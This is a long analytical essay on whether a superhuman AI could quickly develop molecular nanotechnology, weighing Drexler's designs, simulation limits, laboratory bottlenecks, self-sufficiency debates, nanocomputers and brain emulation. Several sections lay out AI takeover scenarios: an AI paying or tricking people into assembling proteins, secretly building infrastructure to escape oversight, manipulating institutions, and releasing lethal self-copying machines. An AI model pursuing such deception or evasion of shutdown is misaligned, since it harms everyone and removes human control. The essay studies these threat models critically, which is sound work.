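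These machines show that people can design programmed assembly, some kinds of copying and driven rotation at the molecular scale. But they handle parts made of thousands of atoms and position them to within nanometres at best, while placing a reactive fragment on diamond requires precision of about a tenth of a nanometre. Drexler's preferred route requires moving from soft machines to stiffer and more precise ones, which no experiment has yet done.

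### Possible, buildable and productive

People on both sides have often treated three different claims as one. The weakest is that physics allows a machine to build things by mechanically guiding chemical reactions. The Osaka and Ottawa experiments leave little doubt that this is possible for single steps, and ribosomes show that molecular machines can follow a long program. These results do not show that every machine in *Nanosystems* would hold together. The factory as a whole remains plausible but unproven until someone produces a full atomic design for the motor or the sorting pumps.

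It is much less certain whether people could build such a factory starting from present tools. Drexler's minimal assembler has about 20 million atoms. Building it one atom at a time with an even chance of making no mistakes would require an error rate of about 3.5 in 100 million. Placing a carbon pair at a prepared site currently fails about seven times in 100, a rate nearly two million times higher. Even the perfect run of 100 at 77 kelvin is weak evidence about such small error rates, because a process with a 3 per cent failure rate would produce such a run about once in 20 attempts. Builders could correct some mistakes, as Blue and colleagues did when they removed a stray silicon atom. They would also need to recharge their tools, since the Ottawa team moves to a fresh molecule after each reaction.

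Success at 4 kelvin is weak evidence that a machine would work at room temperature. Cooling a tool from room temperature to 4 kelvin reduces its wobble nearly ninefold, as much as making it 75 times stiffer would. It also prevents most unwanted rearrangements of atoms.

The least supported claim is that a factory would be as productive as designed. Drexler assumed that each device would perform a million operations a second, about 450 million times faster than the Osaka team's pace of one atom every seven and a half minutes. The team's pace doesn't show how fast a purpose-built machine could work, since most of the time goes into imaging and positioning a large instrument. But no experiment has tested mechanosynthesis at close to Drexler's speed, and the friction and heat that worried Jones would matter most at that speed.

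For the seed AI proposal, how fast a molecular factory works matters nearly as much as whether one can be built. A factory a thousand times slower than Drexler's example would take six weeks to copy itself, and about 14 months instead of ten hours to become a thousand factories.

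## From a superhuman mind to working nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky guessed that a superhuman AI using a microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesizer in the institute's basement would need "a couple of days" to develop full molecular nanotechnology, with a minimum of a couple of hours and a maximum of a couple of weeks. He thought the equipment was remarkably cheap, and he wanted the institute to have it beforehand because an AI only somewhat smarter than people might have trouble renting a laboratory without attracting attention. He gave no calculation for the estimate of a couple of days and admitted that he was no expert.

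The proposal depends heavily on this guess. Until an AI has "rapid infrastructure", meaning a quick way to gain its own manufacturing capacity, it has to work through laboratories, suppliers and employees who can ask questions, refuse or switch it off. Hardly anyone will have time to react if getting it takes only a few days, but if it takes ten years, people will have many chances to intervene, and the AI may find an easier way to gain power.

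### Later versions of the scenario

Yudkowsky left the basement out of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In this route, an AI learns to design proteins for particular jobs, orders them from commercial laboratories over the internet, and pays or tricks someone into combining them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions. This machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined a turnaround of about a week. He explained that an AI would hurry because, if it thought a million times faster than a person, a week of waiting would be equivalent to about 19,000 years of human thinking.

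Yudkowsky gave a deadlier version in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). In this version, the first machine builds "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He called this a lower bound, meaning that a powerful enough AI could do at least this well and would probably think of something better. He also noted that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, but had become quieter since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program with no general intelligence, learned to predict most protein structures.

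Molecular machines matter less in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The AI in the book's extinction story gains its power largely through money, human helpers, an engineered disease and robots. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their forecast to being sure you will lose to a strong chess program without knowing which moves will beat you, and they don't claim that events would follow this story. Their argument could therefore hold even if nanotechnology were impossible, unlike the seed AI proposal of 2000.

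### What thought can and can't replace

Developing a molecular factory involves designing it, simulating parts of the design, testing them, and building the first working machine. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster can do the design work about a thousand times faster. Simulation also needs computers, so it speeds up only if the mind gets more of them or finds better methods. Experiments can go only as fast as their chemistry and instruments allow. Construction is similarly limited because the first machine has to be built with existing tools.

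A superhuman mind would therefore try to do as much as possible by simulation. Physicists have known the equations that govern chemistry since the 1920s, but can solve them exactly only for the smallest systems. Electrons influence one another, so the calculation has to cover every combination of their positions. With ten positions along each of three axes, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and two have a million combinations. The 42 electrons in a molecule of benzene have 10^126 combinations, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

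Faster thinking doesn't shorten that list. Large quantum computers might one day handle some of these problems, but for now every designer has to approximate. The usual method is density functional theory, which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of every combination of their positions. In its standard form, computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take a thousand times as long. The table assumes that a calculation on 100 atoms takes one hour.

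| Atoms | Time on the same computer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 114 years |
| 4 million (the arm in Drexler's 1992 factory) | 7 billion years |

Some methods can avoid much of this growth by ignoring the influence of distant atoms, which works well for insulators such as diamond. Their computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, so the arm would take 40,000 hours, or 40 hours on a thousand computers. But this gives the forces for only one arrangement of the atoms. To follow their motion, a program has to recalculate the forces about every femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) of simulated time. At Drexler's rate of a million operations a second, simulating a single operation takes a billion steps.

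Learned force fields make long simulations more practical. These are neural networks trained on many quantum calculations to predict the forces directly, often thousands of times faster than calculating them. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released a training set of more than 100 million density functional calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, which had taken about six billion processor-hours. A trained network can simulate far larger systems, but it reproduces the errors of the calculations it was trained on. It can also fail on arrangements of atoms unlike any in its training data, and the half-formed bonds of mechanosynthesis may well be such arrangements.

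Small errors in a calculated energy barrier matter because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the barrier. Density functional calculations are often wrong by 0.1 electronvolts, which at room temperature changes the predicted rate about fiftyfold. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, gives an example from the design of diamond-building tools. In one set of simulations, a germanium-based tool failed four times out of five to leave its pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In a later, more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time. The second result surprised titotal because the pair would have had less energy on the tool.

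A better theorist might have known which simulation to trust, but the obvious way to find out is to do the experiment. The designer can also leave a wide margin for error, as Drexler did, and use only reactions whose outcome doesn't depend on an energy difference of a tenth of an electronvolt, though this leaves fewer reactions to choose from. Simulation can still greatly reduce the number of experiments, but it can't show in advance that none will be needed.

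### Two hundred experiments in a row

If developing a molecular factory required 200 experiments, each lasting three days and depending on the result of the one before, the experiments would take 600 days however fast the designer thought. Human researchers who also needed ten days of thought between experiments would take 2,600 days, or about seven years. An infinitely fast thinker would therefore complete the project only 4.3 times as fast.

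People who expect a shorter time have three good replies. One is that experiments can run in parallel, even when they depend on one another. If each experiment has two possible results, the designer can start the next experiment, both possible follow-ups and the four that might come after those at the same time. These seven experiments complete three steps in three days, so all 200 steps take 201 days. Looking ten steps ahead cuts the time to 60 days but needs 1,023 experiments at once, and looking twenty steps ahead would need more than a million.

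The designer can also choose more informative experiments. An experiment with eight equally likely results can reveal as much as three experiments with two results each, so 67 of them might replace the 200. Or the designer can build faster equipment. If each experiment took three hours instead of three days, 200 would take 25 days. With both changes, the experiments would take a little over eight days, which is within Yudkowsky's maximum of two weeks.

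So the example doesn't refute his estimate, but it does show that the estimate depends on how many steps must happen in sequence and how short each can be. Nobody knows either number for a molecular factory. Somebody would also have to build the faster equipment, which may take months.

Yudkowsky thinks people would need fewer experiments if they made better use of the results they already have. In a 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he listed our inefficient use of experimental data among the reasons an AI might suddenly pull ahead. This is plausible, since no person can read every paper on surface chemistry. But published measurements come from different instruments and samples, and often leave out important details. Several explanations may fit them equally well. A superhuman mind could list those explanations faster than we can, but it would still need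 a new measurement to choose between them.

### Ten months on diamond

titotal used the history of diamond mechanosynthesis to show what such measurements involve. Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist who received a grant in 2008 to attempt it, explained in an email what had happened. His group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. On silicon, researchers can usually repair a damaged microscope tip on the sample itself. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. The group gave up on diamond and had much more success with silicon.

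Years of calculations about the best tools for diamond had not revealed this obstacle. A superhuman planner might have foreseen it, since the hardness of diamond is well known, but many laboratory problems have more mundane causes, such as titotal's example of a colleague who has been accidentally contaminating the samples.

Moriarty told titotal that we are "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario, and that nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of progress, factories like those Drexler proposed would take at least 60 years to develop, if they were possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been far too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010, and the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to be selling nanofactories by 2030.

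titotal expected AI to help with coding, calculations and the analysis of microscope images, but doubted that even a superintelligent AI could build the technology in secret within a few years. If the AI relies on people in laboratories, it has to work at their pace. If it wants to do without them, it first needs a highly automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years.

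A commenter replied that the question is what a million superintelligences could do with a whole country's help, since a superintelligent AI could probably make that many copies of itself. The commenter thought these copies could direct people's hands from moment to moment, and might finish an automated laboratory in less than a year, or a few years at most. The commenter put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50 per cent, but the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at 5 per cent. titotal put the chance of diamondoid factories between 0 and 10 per cent, but thought it more than 95 per cent likely that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible.

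These percentages are guesses, as both of them said. Neither expects diamondoid, but the percentages reflect a disagreement about how much help the AI would have and whether it would need to hide. An AI with a million copies and an obedient country would be much less limited by laboratory work, but it would already have most of the power that nanotechnology was supposed to give it.

Part of the essay is now out of date. In 2023 titotal described research on diamond mechanosynthesis as "fairly dead" and said that placing a single pair of carbon atoms on a surface had proved too hard. The Ottawa team has since placed such pairs reliably on prepared silicon. This doesn't solve the problems of diamond, and it took specialists years. But they got past one obstacle by changing the surface and reversing the arrangement of tip and sample. A better designer might find more such changes, and sooner.

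### Proteins and automated laboratories

The best evidence that AI can replace laboratory work comes from proteins. AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures to predict a protein's final shape, without calculating the motion of every electron and atom. Yudkowsky was right that a program could get round the intractable physics, but this one relied on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had collected over half a century. The Ottawa team has published a few hundred attempts at placing carbon atoms, which is far too few for a similar shortcut in mechanosynthesis.

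Designers have since produced proteins that do new jobs. In 2025 Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute reported enzymes for a standard test reaction that differ from every natural protein in more than 140 places. The best one carried out about 30 reactions a second, comparable with many natural enzymes. The group used a design program to find it, without screening a large collection of variants or going through the many rounds of testing once needed.

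The company Chai Discovery reported a similar reduction in testing for antibodies in 2025. About 16 per cent of its AI-designed antibodies attached to their targets, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for earlier computational methods. At these rates, a researcher would expect to test about six designs to get one success, instead of more than a thousand. The figures are the company's own, but other groups have also reported large improvements.

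Automated laboratories shorten the remaining work. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that the language model GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 variations of a protein-making reaction for Ginkgo's robots to test, and had reduced the cost of making the protein by about 40 per cent. Following the parallel strategy, the robots ran the tests in only six rounds, averaging about 6,000 tests each, and the model used the results of each round to plan the next. People still had to handle materials and supervise the equipment, and the model was improving a known process with an easily measured result.

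An automated laboratory can also misread its results quickly. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that its robots had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. In their view, the automated analysis had often misidentified what was in the samples.

These results make the first step of the 2008 scenario more believable than when Yudkowsky wrote it. Programs far below superhuman intelligence can now design proteins that do a chosen job, often with few tests. But an enzyme that repeats one reaction in water is still far from a machine that builds whatever its instructions describe, and no AI has yet designed the machines that would lead from one to the other.

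### Whether the factory frees its owner from the economy

A working factory makes an AI independent only if the factory can run without outside suppliers. The Extropians were debating whether this was possible by 1996, when Daniel Clemmensen claimed that molecular nanotechnology would probably make it cheaper to produce almost anything locally than to ship it, so anyone with a design, matter and energy could drop out of the global economy. Hanson answered that this was not self-evident, because even if goods cost very little to make, someone would still have to invent them, market them and retool for new ones.

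In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) turned this objection into a general criticism of futurists, arguing that those who forecast nanotechnology, space colonies and sudden AI takeovers all imagine a part of the world that hardly depends on the rest. He suspected that such forecasts appeal to us because we evolved in small, largely self-sufficient tribes. Modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour, which he didn't expect people to give up soon. In excerpts he republished during the 2008 debate, he pointed out that Antarctica or the sea floor would be easier to settle than space, yet hardly anyone wants to settle either.

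Hanson also objected that Drexler's factory would have to automate all of manufacturing in a single device, including quality control, waste and recovery from errors, which he thought required AI far beyond what existed. That is a serious problem for human engineers, but much less of a problem for a superhuman mind. In an earlier version of this argument, on a mailing list, Hanson accepted that self-sufficiency was "not physically impossible", so he was disputing whether it would be economical.

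Yudkowsky answered in *Total Nano Domination*, a 2008 post from the same debate. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had hoped to use better software to build better software, but he still depended on other companies for chips and electricity, and his improvements couldn't make those better or cheaper. A molecular factory builds from atoms, so in Yudkowsky's words its surroundings contain "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts". If it can also make solar cells, it has its own energy. Each improvement then helps its owner make the next one without waiting for a supplier.

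He suggested that sending a modern computer back to 1950 probably wouldn't enable anyone to take over the world, because nobody there could make more like it. Sending a nanofactory with a library of useful designs might, because it could make copies of itself.

Yudkowsky also explained why the first such factory might not bring instant power. A factory might make 25, 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need an expensive chip from outside. Suppose chips are 1 per cent of the factory's weight, it can make everything else, and suppliers deliver a kilogram of chips a day. Its owner can then add at most 100 kilograms of factory a day, however fast the machinery works. Growth is linear instead of exponential, and the suppliers can stop it. By the time anyone has a factory that can make 100 per cent of itself, rivals may be nearly as far along.

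*Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* questions whether even 100 per cent would mean full independence. A bacterium can copy all its parts but still depends heavily on its surroundings for food and suitable conditions. Szabo thinks designing a mechanical replicator would be like designing a whole metabolism, with thousands of reactions, and also having to make moving parts work. An early replicator would probably need someone to supply pure ingredients and a controlled environment.

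Even a complete factory needs designs for what it makes. Yudkowsky thought *Nanosystems* was suitably cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that every failed part fails visibly, at once and without damaging anything else. Computers show why this matters, since it takes millions of programmers to make them do what we want even though we control every bit. A group with the first self-copying machines might therefore lack the weapons or other products it needed to use its lead.

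Hanson doubted that production would become local. The Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)* quotes his remark that there is "no general law of increasingly local production". He thought people had generalized too much from the personal computer, and noted that computing was becoming less local again. Local factories can deliver orders sooner, according to a summary of his post *Whither Manufacturing?*, but a large specialized plant might still make most products more cheaply.

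This is a good argument about what companies would buy, but an AI that wants to avoid human control may care very little about cost. It would accept an expensive, inefficient factory if nobody else could shut it down. Hanson himself allowed, in *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003), that the first power to develop fully self-reproducing factories could suddenly gain a large commercial or military lead. The size of the lead would depend on how expensive production had been before, and how suddenly it appeared would depend on how long a factory takes to copy itself.

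In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed less about nanotechnology than about AI. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably let one group dominate if everyone kept their progress secret, but not if they shared it. He considered AI more dangerous because one group might pull ahead even after everyone had shared their progress. He thought nanotechnology would lead to one-sided power mainly if a superhuman mind could do the design work and debugging.

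### Biology and robots instead

Drexler later described a more gradual path. In a 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he distinguished a biomolecular "nano-resolution 3D printer", whose parts would assemble themselves, from a more mature technology made of hard materials. Only the mature form could make everything that modern industry makes, and more. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI was likely to develop as many separate services under human direction. Such services could give people superhuman help designing molecular machines without any single AI controlling the result.

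Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, thought the focus on nanotechnology had been a mistake. In a 2014 book chapter, he called the idea of using it for mass manufacturing and rapid infrastructure highly speculative. He expected a self-improving AI to start with influence over the internet, then use people as tools, and eventually use robots. Robots are slower than assemblers would be, but they already exist, and an AI can control as many as its connections allow.

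Some people who worry about AI have made a similar point to persuade others. *For FAI*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the argument that an AI could defeat human institutions through better planning and manipulation alone. The person making this argument would have dismissed the whole subject if the first thing they heard was that a smart computer leads to nanobots. The more general argument requires much weaker assumptions about physics. It also gives no reason to expect an AI to gain power within days, since manipulating institutions usually takes longer.

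*Creating Friendly AI* offers another defence, based on engineering caution. It assumes nanotechnology within hours or weeks as a deliberately severe test of a design's safety. Yudkowsky also argued that, by simple arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster for billions of people weighs as much as certain disaster for a few million. He didn't follow this arithmetic strictly, and warned that engineers can always choose assumptions so severe that the problem becomes impossible. This defence justifies preparing for nanotechnology within days, but it isn't evidence that an AI could build it that quickly.

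*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, is the most detailed recent account of the robot route, and it puts nanotechnology last. It describes three stages that might follow superhuman AI. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through headphones or screens. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with current physical technology, the whole system could double about once a year. Experience makes each doubling faster, until the third stage, when very small machines can copy themselves in days or weeks.

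The yearly estimate assumes that AI has automated all mental work and that robots can do every necessary physical job, from mining to making chips. The estimate is uncertain, but factories and their output can be measured, unlike the speed at which an assembler copies itself. For the final stage, Davidson and Hadshar rely on past improvements in industry and on how quickly small organisms reproduce. Even their fastest machines would copy themselves much more slowly than Drexler's example factory, which would take about an hour.

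If this sequence is right, an AI would have robot factories and automated laboratories before it tried to build the first molecular factory. It could run many experiments at once and make its own equipment, which would remove much of the bottleneck titotal describes. But the robot economy would need ten doublings to grow a thousandfold, which would take about ten years at the initial pace, so people would have been able to watch the expansion for years before nanotechnology sped it up.

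## From nanotechnology to greater intelligence

If people had nanotechnology before superhuman AI, they could use it to build far more powerful computers, to run a scanned human brain as software, or to place tiny devices at a living person's neurons. Ordinary chips and microscopes have improved greatly since 2000, so it is no longer obvious what molecular machines would add to each of these plans.

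### A computer made of sliding rods

Drexler named computation as the application in the title of his doctoral thesis, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised, and *Nanosystems* has a full chapter on the subject. His computer uses sliding rods instead of electronics. Each rod is about one nanometre wide and has knobs along its length. Where two rods cross, the position of the first determines whether its knob blocks a knob on the second. When the machine pulls the second rod, that rod either slides or stays still, and its position becomes an input for other rods. A designer can combine such crossings to make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit.

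Freitas reports Drexler's figures for a complete computer:

| Feature | Calculated value |
|---|---|
| Logic gates | about 1 million |
| Registers, each storing one bit | about 10,000 |
| Size | a cube 400 nanometres wide |
| Mass | about 10^-16 kilograms |
| Speed | about 10^9 operations a second |
| Power | about 60 nanowatts |

A desktop computer of 1998 was about a tenth as fast as one of Drexler's computers. A hundred million of Drexler's computers would provide the 10^17 operations a second that Yudkowsky allowed for a brain in 1996. Together they would fit in a cube 0.2 millimetres wide and use 6 watts. Removing the heat would be hard, since a solid cubic centimetre of them would give off nearly a megawatt, so the design includes coolant that flows through branching channels at close to the speed of sound.

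An electronic nanocomputer would probably be much faster than a mechanical one, because electrons weigh far less than atoms. Freitas estimates that electronic devices could switch 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast. In 1996 MITRE, a US research organization, reviewed several electronic designs, including some that pass signals without wires. But mechanical parts are easier to model, so Drexler could calculate what they would do.

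*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simpler design that replaces the sliding rods with rigid links turning on joints. These two kinds of part are enough for a general-purpose computer, though the team had not built a working one.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

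E = k_B·T·ln 2

At body temperature this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Drexler's register stores a bit as the position of a ball in a small cavity, with one end for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, the machine lowers a barrier in the middle so that the ball can wander through the whole cavity, and then a rod on a spring pushes the ball to the 0 end. Confining the ball to half the space takes work, as compressing a gas does, and the work turns into heat. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured the heat from erasing a bit stored by a microscopic glass bead in a laser trap, and found that it approached Landauer's limit when they erased the bit slowly.

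The limit applies to erasing information, not to every step of a calculation. A rod that slides and later slides back doesn't have to erase anything, and Drexler calculated that each gate would lose only about 0.013 × 10^-21 joules per cycle. The registers lose more, since erasing 10,000 bits a billion times a second releases at least 30 nanowatts, half the computer's total power. If each of the million gates also erased a bit in every cycle, the minimum would be about 3 microwatts, or 50 times the power Drexler calculated. Freitas reports Merkle's suggestion that a computer that erased hardly anything could use at least a hundred times less energy per instruction, but would run more slowly.

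### Making up for a poor design

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed that people design a "brute force" seed AI that would be ready to run as soon as someone had nanocomputers. The program would make up for its lack of intelligence by examining far more possibilities than a cleverer program would need to.

He took the idea from chess. He believed that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second when it beat Kasparov, who examined two, so one might say the machine was about a billionth as smart. (Deep Blue's real speed was closer to 200 million positions a second, but it made up for weak judgement in the same way.)

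Yudkowsky considered this the most effective way to prepare for nanotechnology arriving first. He expected nanocomputers to be among the earliest products, so the Singularity would follow soon after. He also thought his allies could get them, either on the open market or from Zyvex, a Texas company that was trying to develop assemblers. His condition was that the program must be able to understand what needed improving. He left open whether brute force could reach human intelligence, but thought our evolutionary history made it worth trying.

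Search gains little from faster hardware. If a program considers ten options at each step, a computer 10,000 times as fast lets it look only four steps further ahead. Better judgement can help much more. With enough computing to examine 10^12 sequences, a program that considers ten options per step can look 12 steps ahead, while one that can narrow the options to three can look 25 steps ahead. A program rewriting its own code has far more than ten options at each step. It also has to find out whether a change has made it more intelligent, and there is no clear test for that, like checkmate in chess.

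Evolution produced human intelligence without any judgement, but it had billions of years, enormous populations and a whole planet in which to test them. A computer repeating the process would have to simulate the tests as well as the brains, and nobody knows how much it could safely leave out.

### The hardware came first

Nobody has built Drexler's computer, but computers made of ordinary chips have passed Yudkowsky's 1996 estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^17 operations a second. The fastest supercomputers had reached that speed by 2018. An AI chip of the mid-2020s performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a hundred of them match the estimate. A cluster of 200,000 such chips, about the size of the largest in 2025, can reach 2 × 10^20, or 2,000 times the estimate.

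The cluster might not be able to run 2,000 human minds. Estimates of the brain's computing speed vary enormously because it is unclear what to count. A signal crossing a synapse, the junction between two neurons, might correspond to one arithmetic operation or to thousands. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a simulation on the scale of a human brain needs about 10^19 operations a second, a hundred times Yudkowsky's figure. At that rate, the cluster performs enough operations a second for 20 brains.

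The operations also differ. The figure for the chips is for adding and multiplying short numbers in large, regular blocks, with the data always arriving on time. A simulated brain would spend much of its time passing signals between neurons in an irregular pattern. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of the connections between chips. Their estimate of one to three petabytes of memory is well within the total for 200,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each, but the data also has to reach the right chip quickly.

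Even with these uncertainties, the comparison shows that hardware and software are separate conditions, and that computing power alone did not start the process Yudkowsky expected. If his figure was right, computers had enough power for a human mind by 2018, but nobody had a program that could use it to match one. If his figure was far too low, he was wrong about when the hardware would be ready.

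But good software also depends on hardware. Training one of the leading language models of 2023 took roughly 10^25 operations. Yudkowsky put the computers of 1996 at 10^12 operations a second, which would have made the training take about 300,000 years. Even with the code, he would have found the methods behind these models nearly useless. Nanocomputers in 2005 might have let people build such models years earlier, but they would also have needed enough text for training.

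By Drexler's figures, a kilogram of his nanocomputers would perform 10^25 operations a second, 50,000 times as many as the cluster, and would use about 600 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. With that much computing power, an AI laboratory could run many more experiments, which might remove one of the main limits on self-improvement. Nanotechnology would therefore help greatly by supplying computing power, but there is little reason to think it is necessary for AI at or above human level.

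### What a brain scan has to record

Running a scanned brain as software, known as whole brain emulation, avoids having to design a mind, because it copies one that already works.

In the full *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if you asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory itself, or would report that it had none.

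To build an emulation, researchers need several kinds of data:

- **Wiring.** They have to know which neurons connect to which, down to individual synapses. A complete map of these connections is a connectome.
- **Molecules.** The chemicals that a neuron releases, and the proteins that detect them, affect how strong a connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.
- **Activity.** Recordings from a living brain show how the neurons behave, and let researchers check whether the model behaves in the same way.

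Nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation of the brain would need. A simple model of each neuron might be enough, or the emulation might also have to include glia, the cells that support neurons, as well as hormones and other chemicals that change how whole regions work.

The amount of data in a brain scan depends heavily on its resolution. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 points. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so storing one byte per point takes about 1.2 × 10^21 bytes, or 1.2 zettabytes. Scanning at one nanometre, closer to the size of a single protein, would take a thousand times as much storage.

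### Mapping brains with microscopes

Hospital scanners cannot distinguish individual neurons in living brains. Electron microscopes can show synapses, but only in dead tissue cut into extremely thin slices. At 30 nanometres per slice, a brain 15 centimetres long would become five million slices, and researchers would have to image each one and align it with its neighbours. Tracing the neurons was just as hard. In 1986 researchers published the wiring of a roundworm with about 300 neurons after more than ten years of mostly manual work.

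Nanodevices seemed to offer a way round these problems. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed sending billions of them through the capillaries of a living brain to scan it from inside. Molecular machines might also take apart a preserved brain, recording its structure as they went.

Yudkowsky didn't think nanotechnology was strictly necessary. In 2000, he guessed that uploading would arrive around 2040 without it, but he thought that would be far too slow to compete with AI, which he expected by 2020 on the same assumptions.

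Microscopy has since made a great deal of progress without nanodevices. Zanichelli and colleagues list the state of the maps in 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, from several animals |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brains imaged, checking still under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons |
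| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain |

Faster electron microscopes and AI programs that trace neurons from slice to slice made this possible. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 for recent maps of zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall to about $1 by 2030, which would cut the total to $86 billion. That may be optimistic, because human neurons are larger and more complicated than a zebrafish larva's, and people still have to correct many of the AI's mistakes.

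Light microscopes may prove cheaper. Ordinary light blurs details smaller than about 200 nanometres, so researchers embed the tissue in a gel and make the gel swell. If the tissue expands sixteenfold in each direction, details about 13 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, where the microscope can separate them. This technique, expansion microscopy, also preserves labels that identify particular molecules, which electron microscopes mostly miss. In 2025 Mojtaba Tavakoli, Johann Danzl and colleagues used it to trace neurons and synapses in about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Covering the whole mouse brain would take more than 400,000 such volumes.

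### Why a wiring map isn't a mind

Researchers published the roundworm's wiring in 1986 but still have no complete emulation of the worm. Their models reproduce some of its basic behaviour in a simulated body. Models based on the fruit fly's wiring have correctly predicted how some of its neurons respond during feeding and grooming, but they leave out much of the brain's chemistry. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

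The largest gap is in recordings of activity. As of 2025, nobody had recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at the speed at which neurons fire. Researchers had recorded about half the neurons in a roundworm and about 80 per cent of the brain in a zebrafish larva. They mostly use dyes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active, and take between one and 30 pictures a second, but a neuron can fire a hundred or more times a second. In mice, they can follow about a million neurons, or 1.4 per cent of the brain.

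*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on LessWrong, separates scanning a brain from "functionalization", which means turning the scan into a working model. Nanodevices are probably unnecessary for scanning, since microscopes could map a whole human brain if the cost keeps falling. But nanodevices could be very useful for functionalization, because if they were spread through a living brain they might record far more neurons than light or electrodes can reach. Researchers hope to manage without them by studying small animals, in which they can measure a neuron's behaviour as well as its shape and molecules, and learning to predict the behaviour from the shape and molecules.

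The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Nanocomputers would greatly reduce the hardware and power needed to run one. On Drexler's figures, 10^19 operations a second would take about a milligram of his computers and 600 watts, and the memory would fit in a few cubic millimetres. An emulation that ran faster than a human brain would be at least "weakly" superhuman in Vinge's sense. But nanocomputers would be of no use for this without the necessary brain data, which faster computers can't supply.

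### Devices at every neuron

Kurzweil also wants to use nanodevices to extend living brains. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that during the 2030s these devices will connect the outer layers of the brain to remote computers, so that people can think partly with artificial neurons.

Yudkowsky had proposed something similar as a last resort, which he called "emergency neurotranscendence". If nanotechnology arrived first and the brute-force program failed, people would try every method they could think of to increase a brain's processing power, probably by attaching nanodevices to individual neurons. The aim was to produce someone intelligent enough to write a working seed AI, or at least to get humanity through the dangers of nanotechnology.

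Such devices would have to avoid overheating the brain. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had one of Drexler's computers running at full speed, the computers would produce about 5,000 watts of heat, compared with about 20 for the brain itself. If the devices could add only 2 watts, each could use about 23 trillionths of a watt. By Freitas's estimate, that is enough for about 230,000 instructions a second, or more than a thousand for each signal that a fast neuron sends. So heat doesn't rule out devices that monitor neurons and do simple processing, though most of the extra thinking would have to happen outside the head. Sending the data there would also take energy.

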